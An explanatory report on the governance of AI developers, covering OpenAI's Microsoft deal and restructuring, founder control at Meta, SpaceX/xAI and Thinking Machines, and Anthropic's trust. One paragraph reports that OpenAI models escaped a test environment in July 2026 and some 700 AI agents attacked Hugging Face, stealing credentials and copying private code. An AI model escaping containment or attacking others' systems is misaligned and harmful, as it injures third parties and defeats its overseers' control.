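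In April 2026, OpenAI gained the right to sell through any cloud provider and a cap on its payments to Microsoft, which could help it attract investors before a public offering. Microsoft gained income that a declaration of AGI could not end, and it no longer had to pay OpenAI. On the reported figures, Microsoft gave up to $135 billion in exchange for at most $38 billion. That would be a poor trade if Microsoft had expected to collect most of the larger sum, but its large stake in OpenAI meant it kept an interest in part of the money it gave up.

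Fixed dates can also give OpenAI a reason to delay. It could finish a powerful model in late 2032 and hold it back until Microsoft's licence expired. It could also postpone some revenue until 2031, although this wouldn't help if it had already reached the cap. But both dates are public and easy to check, so each company can plan around them.

The more serious drawback of a fixed date is that it cannot take account of how capable or dangerous the technology has become. The clause's original purpose, in the 2019 contract, was to have OpenAI's board judge that. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2027, Microsoft can use it through 2032, whatever the board thinks of the risks, unless some other term of the contract lets the board refuse. A date does work well for dividing revenue, because it matters little to the public whether Microsoft receives $38 billion or $60 billion.

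## OpenAI's restructuring under investor deadlines, 2024 to 2026

While OpenAI was renegotiating with Microsoft, it was also trying to end its nonprofit's control of the business. Investors made some of their funding conditional on the change, which gave OpenAI a deadline. The nonprofit kept control, but on narrower terms, after two state attorneys general examined the plan for a year or more.

### How investors created the deadline

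OpenAI's old structure capped investors' returns and gave them no vote on changing it, so they attached conditions to their money. Investors in the 2024 funding round could convert their investment to debt if OpenAI did not restructure. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, could reduce the investment it had promised in 2025 if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year.

A company owes its lenders a fixed amount, and its shareholders get whatever remains after those debts are paid. Suppose an investor put in $1 billion in October 2024, when OpenAI was valued at $157 billion. In January 2025 the company was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of $340 billion, according to figures collected by the campaign Not For Private Gain. At that valuation, the stake would have been worth about $2 billion on paper. Swapping it for a $1 billion debt would have made sense only if a failed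 restructuring cut OpenAI's value by half or more. The right to swap was therefore mainly insurance for investors. It was dangerous for OpenAI, which was losing money, because investors would all want repayment when new money was hardest to find.

A right to cut a promised investment puts more immediate pressure on a company. Suppose an investor has promised $10 billion and can hold back $4 billion if the company misses a December deadline. Anyone whose consent the company needs can then cost it $4 billion just by waiting. The investor sets the deadline to hurry the company, but it also gives more leverage to everyone else with a veto. At OpenAI, the deadline strengthened Microsoft, which had approval rights over the conversion, and the attorneys general.

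SoftBank might not have used its right to hold back money. When the restructuring closed in October 2025, OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. If SoftBank's price was near the $340 billion reported in January, it would have given up shares worth almost $1.5 billion for every $1 billion it held back. But the higher valuation probably assumed that the restructuring would succeed. If it failed, OpenAI could not safely count on SoftBank to invest the full amount.

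### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would become a separate charity working on health care, education and science, with shares in the company but no special power over it. According to press reports in January 2025, those shares would be worth about $30 billion, or between 9 and 19 percent of the company, depending on the company's valuation.

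Former employees and other critics objected in April 2025. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to build it. The letter contended that control over how the technology is developed and governed was so important to that purpose that giving it up would breach the directors' duty to the public. On this view, a higher price would not have justified giving up control. A separate group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

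The price also mattered because the old structure entitled the nonprofit to all profits above the investors' caps. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion beyond those caps, the ordinary 26 percent stake the nonprofit finally got would bring in $260 billion of it, instead of the full amount. But if profits never reached the caps, the nonprofit's old equity of about 2 percent would have been worth far less than the new stake.

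On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Ten days later, it told California's attorney general in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI may also have wanted to prevent a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. In February the *Financial Times* had reported that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against one. Such rights protect the directors who hold them from any unwelcome buyer, whether or not they support the mission.

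The May announcement also left a large gap. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the nonprofit could choose the company's directors, but those directors would only have to balance the mission against other interests, as in any public benefit corporation, and would not have to put it first.

### How the attorneys general came to hold a veto

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had no vote at OpenAI, but under charity law either could have asked a court to stop the restructuring. Delaware's, Kathleen Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in that state, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere. OpenAI might have won in court, but probably not before the end of the year, so with investors' money at stake the threat of a lawsuit worked much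 like a veto.

Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on October 9, 2024, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis as financial adviser. Delaware courts were then considering a dispute over the veto rights of Moelis's founder. On October 27, 2025, OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day. California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan.

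| | Old structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the whole business | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the directors, approves listed changes and oversees safety |
| Decisions on which the mission comes first | All | None | Safety and security only |
| Special right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | About $30 billion | 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

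The California agreement opens with several paragraphs about OpenAI's jobs and economic value to the state, and its first term keeps the company's headquarters there. This suggests that OpenAI, too, had leverage in the bargaining because it could leave the state, although moving would not have freed it from Delaware's conditions.

Bonta promised not to object, which is different from giving approval. His promise depends on OpenAI having given his office accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his rights. The agreement has no expiry date and ends only if both sides consent in writing.

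### What the OpenAI Foundation controls

The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The Foundation holds special Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. It can also remove them, "at any time" according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, the company had seven directors, so the limit was two a year. The Foundation held 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors 47 percent. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, the other shareholders need 66.7 of their 74 percentage points, or about nine votes in ten, which they cannot reach without Microsoft. The Foundation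 would then choose the replacements, so investors could not use removals to install their own board.

The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to do any of the following:

- change its corporate governance guidelines
- change the part of its certificate of incorporation that states the mission
- sell itself or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create new stock that votes on directors, with some exceptions
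- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm

Choosing the chief executive and signing a contract for computing power are not on the list. The company's own board decides those.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and may attend all the company's board meetings, but he is not a company director. On safety and security issues, the company's certificate also requires its directors to consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. This rule is stricter than the balancing duty, because directors who disagreed would at least have to base their arguments on the mission.

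### What happens if the two boards disagree

The answer depends on the subject, and only one kind of dispute has an express tie-breaking rule.

| Disputed question | Who prevails |
|---|---|
| Staff, technology or other help the Foundation needs from the company | The Foundation's board, if the two cannot agree |
| Safety and security, including releases | The Foundation's safety committee, through an approval right set out in a contract |
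| One of the six changes listed above | Nobody; without the Foundation's consent, things stay as they are |
| Any other business decision | The company's board, unless the Foundation replaces its members |
| Whether OpenAI has broken its agreement with California | The Superior Court in San Francisco |

Suppose the safety committee holds back a new model for three months and the company's board thinks the delay is unnecessary. The directors cannot object that the delay will cost $5 billion in sales. They can argue that releasing the model would serve humanity, for instance by helping doctors, but the committee's decision stands. If they released the model anyway, the Foundation could go to court over the contract or dismiss the directors, and the attorneys general could step in if the Foundation did neither.

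The company might instead claim that the matter is commercial and unrelated to safety. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders do not know who would settle that argument. Ben & Jerry's and Unilever disputed a similar boundary for years.

A clash between the boards is also unlikely, because they have nearly the same members. At closing, all of the Foundation's eight directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including Sam Altman. For the Foundation to dismiss the company's board, most of those seven would have had to vote to remove themselves. Every member of the safety committee except Kolter also had a seat on the company's board. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The overlap reduces the chance of a deadlock, but it also weakens the reason for having two boards.

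The attorneys general required a second Foundation-only director within a year. California's text calls for a "current" director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI had also described an existing director making that change. The OpenAI Foundation instead appointed an outsider, Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also joined the safety committee. An independent specialist may well be more useful there than a director who had given up a company seat, but the appointment did not reduce the number of directors who sit on both boards. OpenAI had added two directors to both boards in July 2026. If nobody has left since, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors serve on both.

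### The case that the terms bind

Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, counts this as evidence that the committee can use its powers. The testimony does not show how long the delays were or why the committee asked for them, so it is hard to know whether they cost OpenAI much. The company might still resist a more expensive delay.

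The terms also give the attorneys general specific obligations to enforce. They can now cite a missing report, an unpublished change or a safety committee that has lost its authority, whereas before 2025 they would have had to show that directors had breached a broad duty to humanity. OpenAI's executives must meet the California attorney general's office quarterly, and members of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year. The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a material cut in its Class N rights.

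Notice is weaker than a right of approval, since an attorney general who objected would still have to go to court within about three weeks. The Foundation can give up its Class N shares if its board decides to, and it can change the committee's authority after notifying California. These terms therefore protect the mission from the company and its investors much better than from the Foundation's directors.

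### The case that little has changed since 2023

The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, though he was back within five days. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, overlooked this when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the current directors as largely deferring to Altman. If so, the Foundation's legal powers will matter only when he agrees with their use.

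The Foundation also appears to lack the staff to check what the company tells it. By September 2026 it had hired people to make grants, but Not For Private Gain found no sign that it employed anyone to oversee safety, and the Foundation had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The agreement entitles the Foundation to whatever staff its board judges it reasonably needs, so a shortage would be partly the Foundation's own choice.

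This oversight was tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They stole credentials and copied private code. On June 27, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company took a week to realize that its models were behind the attack. By September it had not disclosed whether the safety committee knew of the earlier warnings, though it said the committee would oversee the investigation. The committee's broad power to review how OpenAI develops models might have helped, provided its members were told in time, but its power to halt a release would not have, because the danger arose during testing.

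The Foundation also has money at stake. By September its shares were worth close to $200 billion, so a delay that lowered OpenAI's value by 1 percent would cost it about $2 billion. Its warrant pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, which Not For Private Gain warns could lead it to favour speed over caution. When the company's directors decide on safety, they are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests, including the Foundation's. But that money pays for the Foundation's charitable work, and directors who sit on both boards are unlikely to forget it.

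None of the terms would stop employees from leaving together or Microsoft from hiring them. That threat defeated the directors in 2023, when the nonprofit had more legal power than the Foundation does now. The new terms probably work best for smaller questions, such as whether to delay a model's release by a month, because few employees would resign over that. They would be much less useful if the Foundation decided to remove the chief executive.

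### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, a founder of OpenAI, sued to try to enforce the original promise directly. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and accused Altman and Greg Brockman of turning a charity into a money-making business behind his back (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). He sought hundreds of billions of dollars from the defendants, who included Microsoft. He also wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations were unconditional and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google.

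The jury never ruled on those arguments. On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and said substantial evidence supported it. The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits.

The time limit ran from a different date for each of the three claims: August 5, 2021, August 5, 2022 and November 14, 2021, according to The American Bazaar. OpenAI argued that any harm to Musk had happened before those dates. He had discussed a for-profit company with the other founders in 2017, and OpenAI had announced its capped-profit arm in 2019, so it was hard for him to argue that he had discovered the change only recently.

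Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, saying that the ruling would set a precedent for looting charities. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, thinks such appeals rarely succeed because time limits are usually clear rules. If the appeal did succeed, a court would probably still have to decide whether Musk was right about the promise.

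The case leaves open whether a founding promise binds a company like OpenAI, but it shows how hard such a promise is to enforce when the company moves away from it gradually. A donor who sues after the first small step may have little harm to show, and one who waits until the change is obvious may be too late, like the shareholder in the Moelis case. The attorneys general are better placed because they have signed terms and regular meetings where they can notice a breach. Whether they act still depends on who holds those offices and how willing they are to fight a large employer.

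### OpenAI's plans to list its shares

On June 8, 2026, OpenAI said it had filed confidential papers for a stock market listing. It had not chosen a date and warned that "it may be a while", because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, saying OpenAI had a lot to do first on safety, alignment and cooperation with governments (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

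A listing would not by itself reopen the 2025 terms. It does not require 21 days' notice to California, and the Foundation would keep its power to appoint directors for as long as it held the Class N shares. The terms would be reopened if bankers or new investors wanted that power reduced. The Foundation's board would have to consent, and California would have 21 days to respond. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract will survive a listing.

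New shares would slowly dilute the Foundation's ordinary stake. If OpenAI increased its share count by 10 percent, a 26 percent holding would fall to 23.6 percent. Shareholders who wanted to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes would then need 87 percent of the other votes instead of 90 percent.

Listing would also lower the stake that shareholders need to sue over the balancing duty. If OpenAI were valued at $500 billion, the minimum would fall from $10 billion to $2 million. Investors who met it could sue whether they thought OpenAI reckless or too cautious. If the safety committee's contract counts as material, OpenAI would have to publish it, which would reveal what the committee can approve.

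## Founders with the deciding vote at Meta, xAI and Thinking Machines, 2012 to 2026

Meta, xAI and Thinking Machines Lab prevent deadlock by giving one founder enough votes to win any dispute, whereas OpenAI's restructuring left power divided among two boards, a group of investors and two attorneys general. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's votes come from his shares. Elon Musk controls xAI through its parent company, SpaceX. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, reportedly has a vote on the Thinking Machines board that outweighs all the others combined.

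### How Zuckerberg controls Meta

Meta, which went public as Facebook in 2012, has two classes of stock. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. Zuckerberg held 99.8 percent of the Class B shares on April 1, 2026, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026).

| Holder | Shares (millions) | Votes (millions) | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | 342 | 3,419 | 60.8% |
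| Everyone else | 2,196 | 2,201 | 39.2% |

Zuckerberg therefore has a majority of the votes with 13.5 percent of the shares. If one person holds all the ten-vote shares, about 9.1 percent of all shares is enough for a majority. Meta could issue about 1.2 billion more Class A shares before Zuckerberg lost his majority.

Meta's other shareholders cannot end this arrangement by vote. Ending it would require amending the company's charter, and Zuckerberg controls every step of that process. He elects the board, holds a majority of the votes and owns nearly all of the Class B shares, whose holders would vote separately on the amendment.

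### What Meta's other shareholders want

Some shareholders regularly ask Meta to move to one vote per share. The proposal's supporters say that 84 percent of outside shareholders backed the idea in 2024 (PRI, *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*) and 88 percent did in 2025. In 2026 the pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management proposed it again and suggested a transition of up to seven years. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records that the proposal lost on May 27 by 1.31 billion votes to 3.65 billion, and that all nine other shareholder proposals also failed.

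*Meta AGM Results*, a post in a corporate governance newsletter, recalculates the results without Zuckerberg's votes, assuming he cast them all against the shareholders' proposals.

| Proposal | Support, all votes | Support, without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a vote on executive pay every year | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| Give every share one vote | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publish voting results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |
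| Report on oversight of data used for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Assess data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on linking executive pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

If each of Zuckerberg's shares had carried one vote, the equal-votes proposal would have won about 70 percent support even with him voting against it. The proposal was only a request, so the board could still have refused. The two AI proposals would still have failed, because most outside shareholders also opposed them. Equal votes would make Zuckerberg easier to remove, but these results give little reason to expect the new majority to supervise AI more closely.

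Meta's board replies that the two classes of shares let it focus on the long term, and that all its members except Zuckerberg are independent. But those directors depend on his votes. John Elkann won re-election in 2026 with only 44.6 percent of the votes other than Zuckerberg's. Railpen's *Pre-Declaration* (2026), a statement by a British pension investor, argues that any early advantages of dual-class shares fade quickly and that Meta should at least publish its voting results by share class.

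### xAI's merger into SpaceX

xAI, which makes the Grok models, used to be a separate company. It acquired the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both mergers as deals between companies under common control, which in practice meant that Musk was in charge on both sides. A shareholder with concerns about Grok now has to raise them at a company that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet.

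SpaceX moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024, according to Fortune (2026). Its registration to sell shares to the public took effect on June 11, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Investor Updates* (2026). The control terms below come from SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a version of the prospectus that it filed on June 3.

At SpaceX, as at Meta, Class A shares carry one vote and Class B shares carry ten. Musk was due to hold about 46 percent of the shares and 82 percent of the votes after the sale, or 84 percent of the votes counting his options. Roughly a fifth of all the votes come from shares that he can vote but has not yet earned, though he would have a large majority without them. He will earn most of those shares only if SpaceX establishes a permanent colony of a million people on Mars (Ervine 2026, *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes 'Moonshot' Literal*).

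Class B holders also elect 51 percent of the directors, rounded up. On an eight-member board, 51 percent is 4.08, so they choose five, and the two groups of directors can never split 4–4. In 2017 Musk had told OpenAI's founders that his control of their proposed company would shrink as its board grew. His control of SpaceX cannot shrink that way, because Class B holders elect the same percentage of directors however large the board becomes. The right lasts as long as a single Class B share exists, so in principle the holder of that last share could choose most of the board, which is more than the holder of Giant Food's ten-dollar share could do.

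Only a vote of the Class B holders can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. He owns more than 90% of that class, so nobody can remove him without his agreement. By contrast, OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023.

### The limits on lawsuits and proposals at SpaceX

Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can sometimes bring a derivative suit, in which they sue directors or officers on the company's behalf. SpaceX allows this only for shareholders who own at least 3 percent of the company, alone or together, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offering price. At a listed Delaware public benefit corporation, a stake worth $2 million is enough for a suit over the balancing duty. Among SpaceX's officers and directors, only Musk and Antonio Gracias, whose investment funds own almost 4 percent, are above the 3 percent threshold.

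Shareholders who meet the threshold still have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. The suit would fail against an executive who honestly but carelessly approved the release of a dangerous model without knowingly breaking the law.

SpaceX also requires shareholders to sue in the Texas Business Court. If another court refuses to send a case there, the case goes to arbitration. Shareholders give up jury trials and class actions, in which many small investors share the cost of one case. A critic quoted in Fortune objects that arbitration also removes the normal right of appeal. SpaceX acknowledges that courts could refuse to enforce some of these rules, although a federal court has upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company.

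The rules for shareholder proposals are almost as strict. A proposer must own 3 percent of the voting shares, have held them for six months, and solicit the holders of at least 67 percent of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk together hold less than a fifth of the votes, so the proposer has to ask Musk for his support. A proposal like NorthStar's would probably never reach a vote. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) wrote to SpaceX on June 9 to object to its share structure and defend the principle of one share, one vote.

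### Murati's vote at Thinking Machines

*The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025) discusses a report by The Information on a $2 billion investment in Thinking Machines, led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Under the reported terms, Murati would have one more board vote than all the other directors combined. The company declined to comment.

On a five-member board, Murati would have five votes and the other four directors would have four between them, so a motion would need five of the nine votes to pass.

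| Who supports the motion | One vote each | With Murati's extra votes |
|---|---|---|
| Murati alone | Fails, 1–4 | Passes, 5–4 |
| Murati and one other director | Fails, 2–3 | Passes, 6–3 |
| The other four directors | Passes, 4–1 | Fails, 4–5 |

Adding directors would not weaken her, because on a nine-member board she would have nine votes and the others would have eight. A casting vote, which only breaks ties, would not help her against four opponents.

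Section 141(d) of Delaware's corporation statute permits such a rule if it is in the charter. It also says that when directors have unequal votes, the statute's references to a majority of directors mean a majority of their votes. Under Delaware's default rules, Murati alone could therefore form a quorum, and the other four could not hold a valid meeting without her. The rule prevents deadlock unless she chooses to stay away or abstain. If she attended but abstained, the other four would be one vote short even if they all agreed.

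Extra votes on the board don't protect a director if shareholders can remove her. The Information also reported that the founding team's shares would carry 100 times the normal votes, so founders holding just under 1 percent of all shares would have a majority of the votes. But these extra votes belong to the whole founding team, and a founder who joined a competitor could keep them unless they lapse when someone leaves.

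### The departures of January 2026

On January 14, 2026, Murati told a staff meeting that she had fired Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the chief technology officer. She said he had performed poorly and talked to competitors, according to The Decoder's summary of reporting by The Information. During the meeting, co-founder Luke Metz and researcher Sam Schoenholz resigned by Slack message, which reportedly surprised her. OpenAI announced that day that it was hiring all three (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). Another co-founder had left for Meta the previous autumn, so three of the original six were gone.

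Murati replaced Zoph with Soumith Chintala, according to Storyboard18's *Mira Murati’s thinking machines loses co-founders as senior leaders return to OpenAI* (2026). Thinking Machines, then worth $12 billion, had hoped to raise money at a valuation of $50 billion. The Decoder wrote that the departures could put that fundraising at risk.

If Murati had the reported vote, no director could have stopped her from dismissing Zoph, but she could not have used that vote to make Metz and Schoenholz stay. People who cannot outvote a founder can still leave, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in a 2023 letter that Murati was the first to sign.

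Her voting power did not necessarily cause the departures. Researchers also leave companies with ordinary boards, as Anthropic's founders did, and most employees have no vote on any board. However, the departures weaken one argument for investing on these terms. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures told Garfinkle that if Thinking Machines failed, a company like Microsoft would probably pay one or two billion dollars to hire its team, so investors could expect their money back. But OpenAI hired three of the team's leading members without buying the company.

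### The case for and against a founder's last word

Supporters of founder control say it speeds up decisions because the founder doesn't have to negotiate with a divided board, makes clear who is responsible if a decision turns out badly, and protects the company from short-term pressure. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures sees Murati's deciding vote as a useful innovation because investors usually gain board seats with each funding round and can end up controlling the company.

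Protection from investors matters most when a founder wants to spend heavily. In October 2025, alarm about Meta's AI spending reduced the company's market value by $214 billion, according to the shareholders who proposed equal votes, but they could not make Zuckerberg spend less. SpaceX's AI business made an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, more than the $4.4 billion that its satellite internet business earned. A founder could use the same freedom to delay a dangerous model at great cost, or to release one that every other director thought unsafe.

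Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objects that a board cannot do its main job of checking major decisions if the founder wins every vote. Suppose a founder misjudges one release in ten and each of five ordinary directors misjudges one in five. If the directors' mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be wrong about 6 percent of the time, so the board errs less often than the founder. This advantage shrinks if the directors all rely on the same misleading information, as OpenAI's directors feared they were doing in 2023.

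Succession is a further weakness. SpaceX tells investors that it depends heavily on Musk and that finding a successor could be slow and uncertain. Class B shares normally lose their extra votes when sold, but keep them in some transfers to relatives and in some estate planning. Control of a leading AI developer could therefore pass to heirs whom neither the board nor the other shareholders chose. A sunset clause ending the extra votes at a founder's death or departure would prevent this and still leave the founder free to act until then.

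### What stock returns can show

Founder control has become much more common. In 2012, when Facebook listed, 6 of the 40 technology companies that went public in the United States had dual-class shares. In 2025, 15 of 31 did (Ritter, 2026, *Initial Public Offerings*). *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) places Anthropic's Class F share, which gives its co-founders 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, in this trend.

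Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, also compared returns over the first three years of trading for companies that listed between 1980 and 2024. The right-hand column compares each company with others of similar size and similar market value relative to book value.

| Type of company | Number | Average return relative to the market | Relative to similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
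| Technology, dual-class | 309 | +13.8% | +18.6% |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | −15.4% | −2.4% |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | −17.1% | −12.1% |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | −25.8% | −13.8% |

Dual-class technology companies did much better than single-class ones, but their share structure may not be the reason. Investors give up control mainly to founders whose companies already look exceptional, and Sands attributed Murati's terms partly to her "extreme leverage". The two groups also come largely from different periods. By Ritter's yearly counts, nearly half of the dual-class technology companies went public in 2015 or later, compared with about 7 percent of the single-class ones. Three years is also too short to test Railpen's claim that the benefits fade, or to cover a founder's decline or succession.

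Returns are an even weaker guide to safety. A company's share price reflects harm to other people only to the extent that the company is likely to pay for it through fines, lawsuits or lost customers. Rare disasters may not appear in the data. If each of the 309 companies had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be about a 40 percent chance that none did so within three years. Most of those companies never built advanced AI, so even a record with no catastrophes would be little evidence about whether one person should have final say over it.

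## Anthropic's trust and the shareholder override, 2023 to September 2026

Anthropic began with nearly the opposite of the arrangements at Meta and SpaceX. In 2023 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, the right to choose a growing number of its directors, eventually most of the board. This power lets the Trust guard the company's mission, but a large enough majority of the shareholders it restrains can change the arrangement or take the power away without the Trust's consent.

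### How the trust works

The idea dates from 2021, when Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its Series A funding round. Anthropic said in 2023 that it had spent the time since then improving the legal structure. When its Series C round closed, it amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds. Like Giant Food's ten-dollar share, this stock has little economic value and exists to elect directors. The trust can also remove the directors it elects. It originally held 1,000 Class T shares, which Anthropic merged into one in September 2026 without reducing the trust's power.

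The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and trustees now elect their own successors for one-year terms. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before each appointment, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman. All three were Anthropic's outside lawyers on the design, so they know the documents well but are not neutral about them.

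Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim, in this case the same aim as the company's. Most trusts instead have beneficiaries, such as the children of a family, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. The trust agreement gives the right to enforce it to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, but not to members of the public.

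The trustees do not manage the company. They can ask it for any information or resources they reasonably need, although Anthropic may withhold confidential customer information or refuse a request whose cost is clearly out of proportion to its benefit. Anthropic must also warn them before it takes certain major steps. According to *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, the trust was to get five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying half or more of the votes. The September 2026 charter also requires notice before Anthropic transfers a sufficiently capable model, as loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, reports. (The author is a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong.)

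Receiving notice of a decision does not give the trust the power to veto it. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the trust can block important decisions. Under the published rules, the trustees could do so only indirectly, by persuading the directors they elected to vote against a decision or by replacing them with directors who would.

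### When the trust gained the right to a majority

Accounts of the trust give different dates for its board majority because they describe different events. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust would elect most of the board within four years, but the charter allowed this to happen sooner. The last stage would begin on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

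The funding condition was met first. The last stage began in November 2024, so the board must have made its finding around March of that year. Anthropic then had five board seats. The trust started with the right to fill one of them and gained a second in July 2024 and a third in November. But its appointees did not make up a majority of the board until April 2026, about seventeen months after it gained the right to appoint a majority.

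### Three ways to change the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make important changes to the trust or its rights. They write that the charter, the trust agreement and the main contracts between the trust and the company all use the same three.

1. The trustees and the shareholders agree on the change.
2. The trustees and Anthropic's directors agree on it. This route was open only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. After that, the trustees could have sought approval from directors they had chosen themselves.
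3. A supermajority of shareholders makes the change without the trustees.

Anthropic calls the third route a "failsafe". It considered the trust an experiment and thought it unlikely that anyone would get such a structure right on the first attempt. It also planned to make the override harder as it gained experience and its technology became more powerful.

The 2024 post quotes the charter's thresholds, which rose in November 2025, one year after the last stage began. Shareholders can meet them in either of two ways.

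| Way of reaching the threshold | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate votes, all of which must succeed: | | |
| – voting common stock held by the founders | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| – Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| – all other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Or one vote of all voting shares together | At least 75% | At least 85% |

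The trust's own shares do not count, and neither does preferred stock without votes.

The override can take fewer votes than the 85 percent figure that people often quote alone. Suppose the founders hold 40 of 100 votes, Series A investors 10, other preferred investors 40, and employees and others 10. Before November 2025, the three separate votes would have taken 21, 6 and 21 votes, or 48 in total, so shareholders with less than half the votes could have overridden the trust. Since then, they would have needed 30, 5 and 30, or 65 in total.

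In the example, investors could not do this alone. If founders with 16 of the 40 founder votes refused, the combined vote could reach only 84 percent, and the separate founders' vote only 60 percent. Founders with a large enough stake can therefore protect the trust against the investors. Anthropic had not published how many votes each group held, so outsiders could not tell how closely the example matched the real figures.

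### What the charter covers and what stayed unpublished

According to the 2024 post, changing the charter's provisions on the trust also required the votes of at least 75 percent of the board. On a board of five, that would mean four directors, including at least two of the trust's three directors. On a board of seven, it would mean six, including at least three of the trust's four. The trustees could also replace any director who was about to agree to a change.

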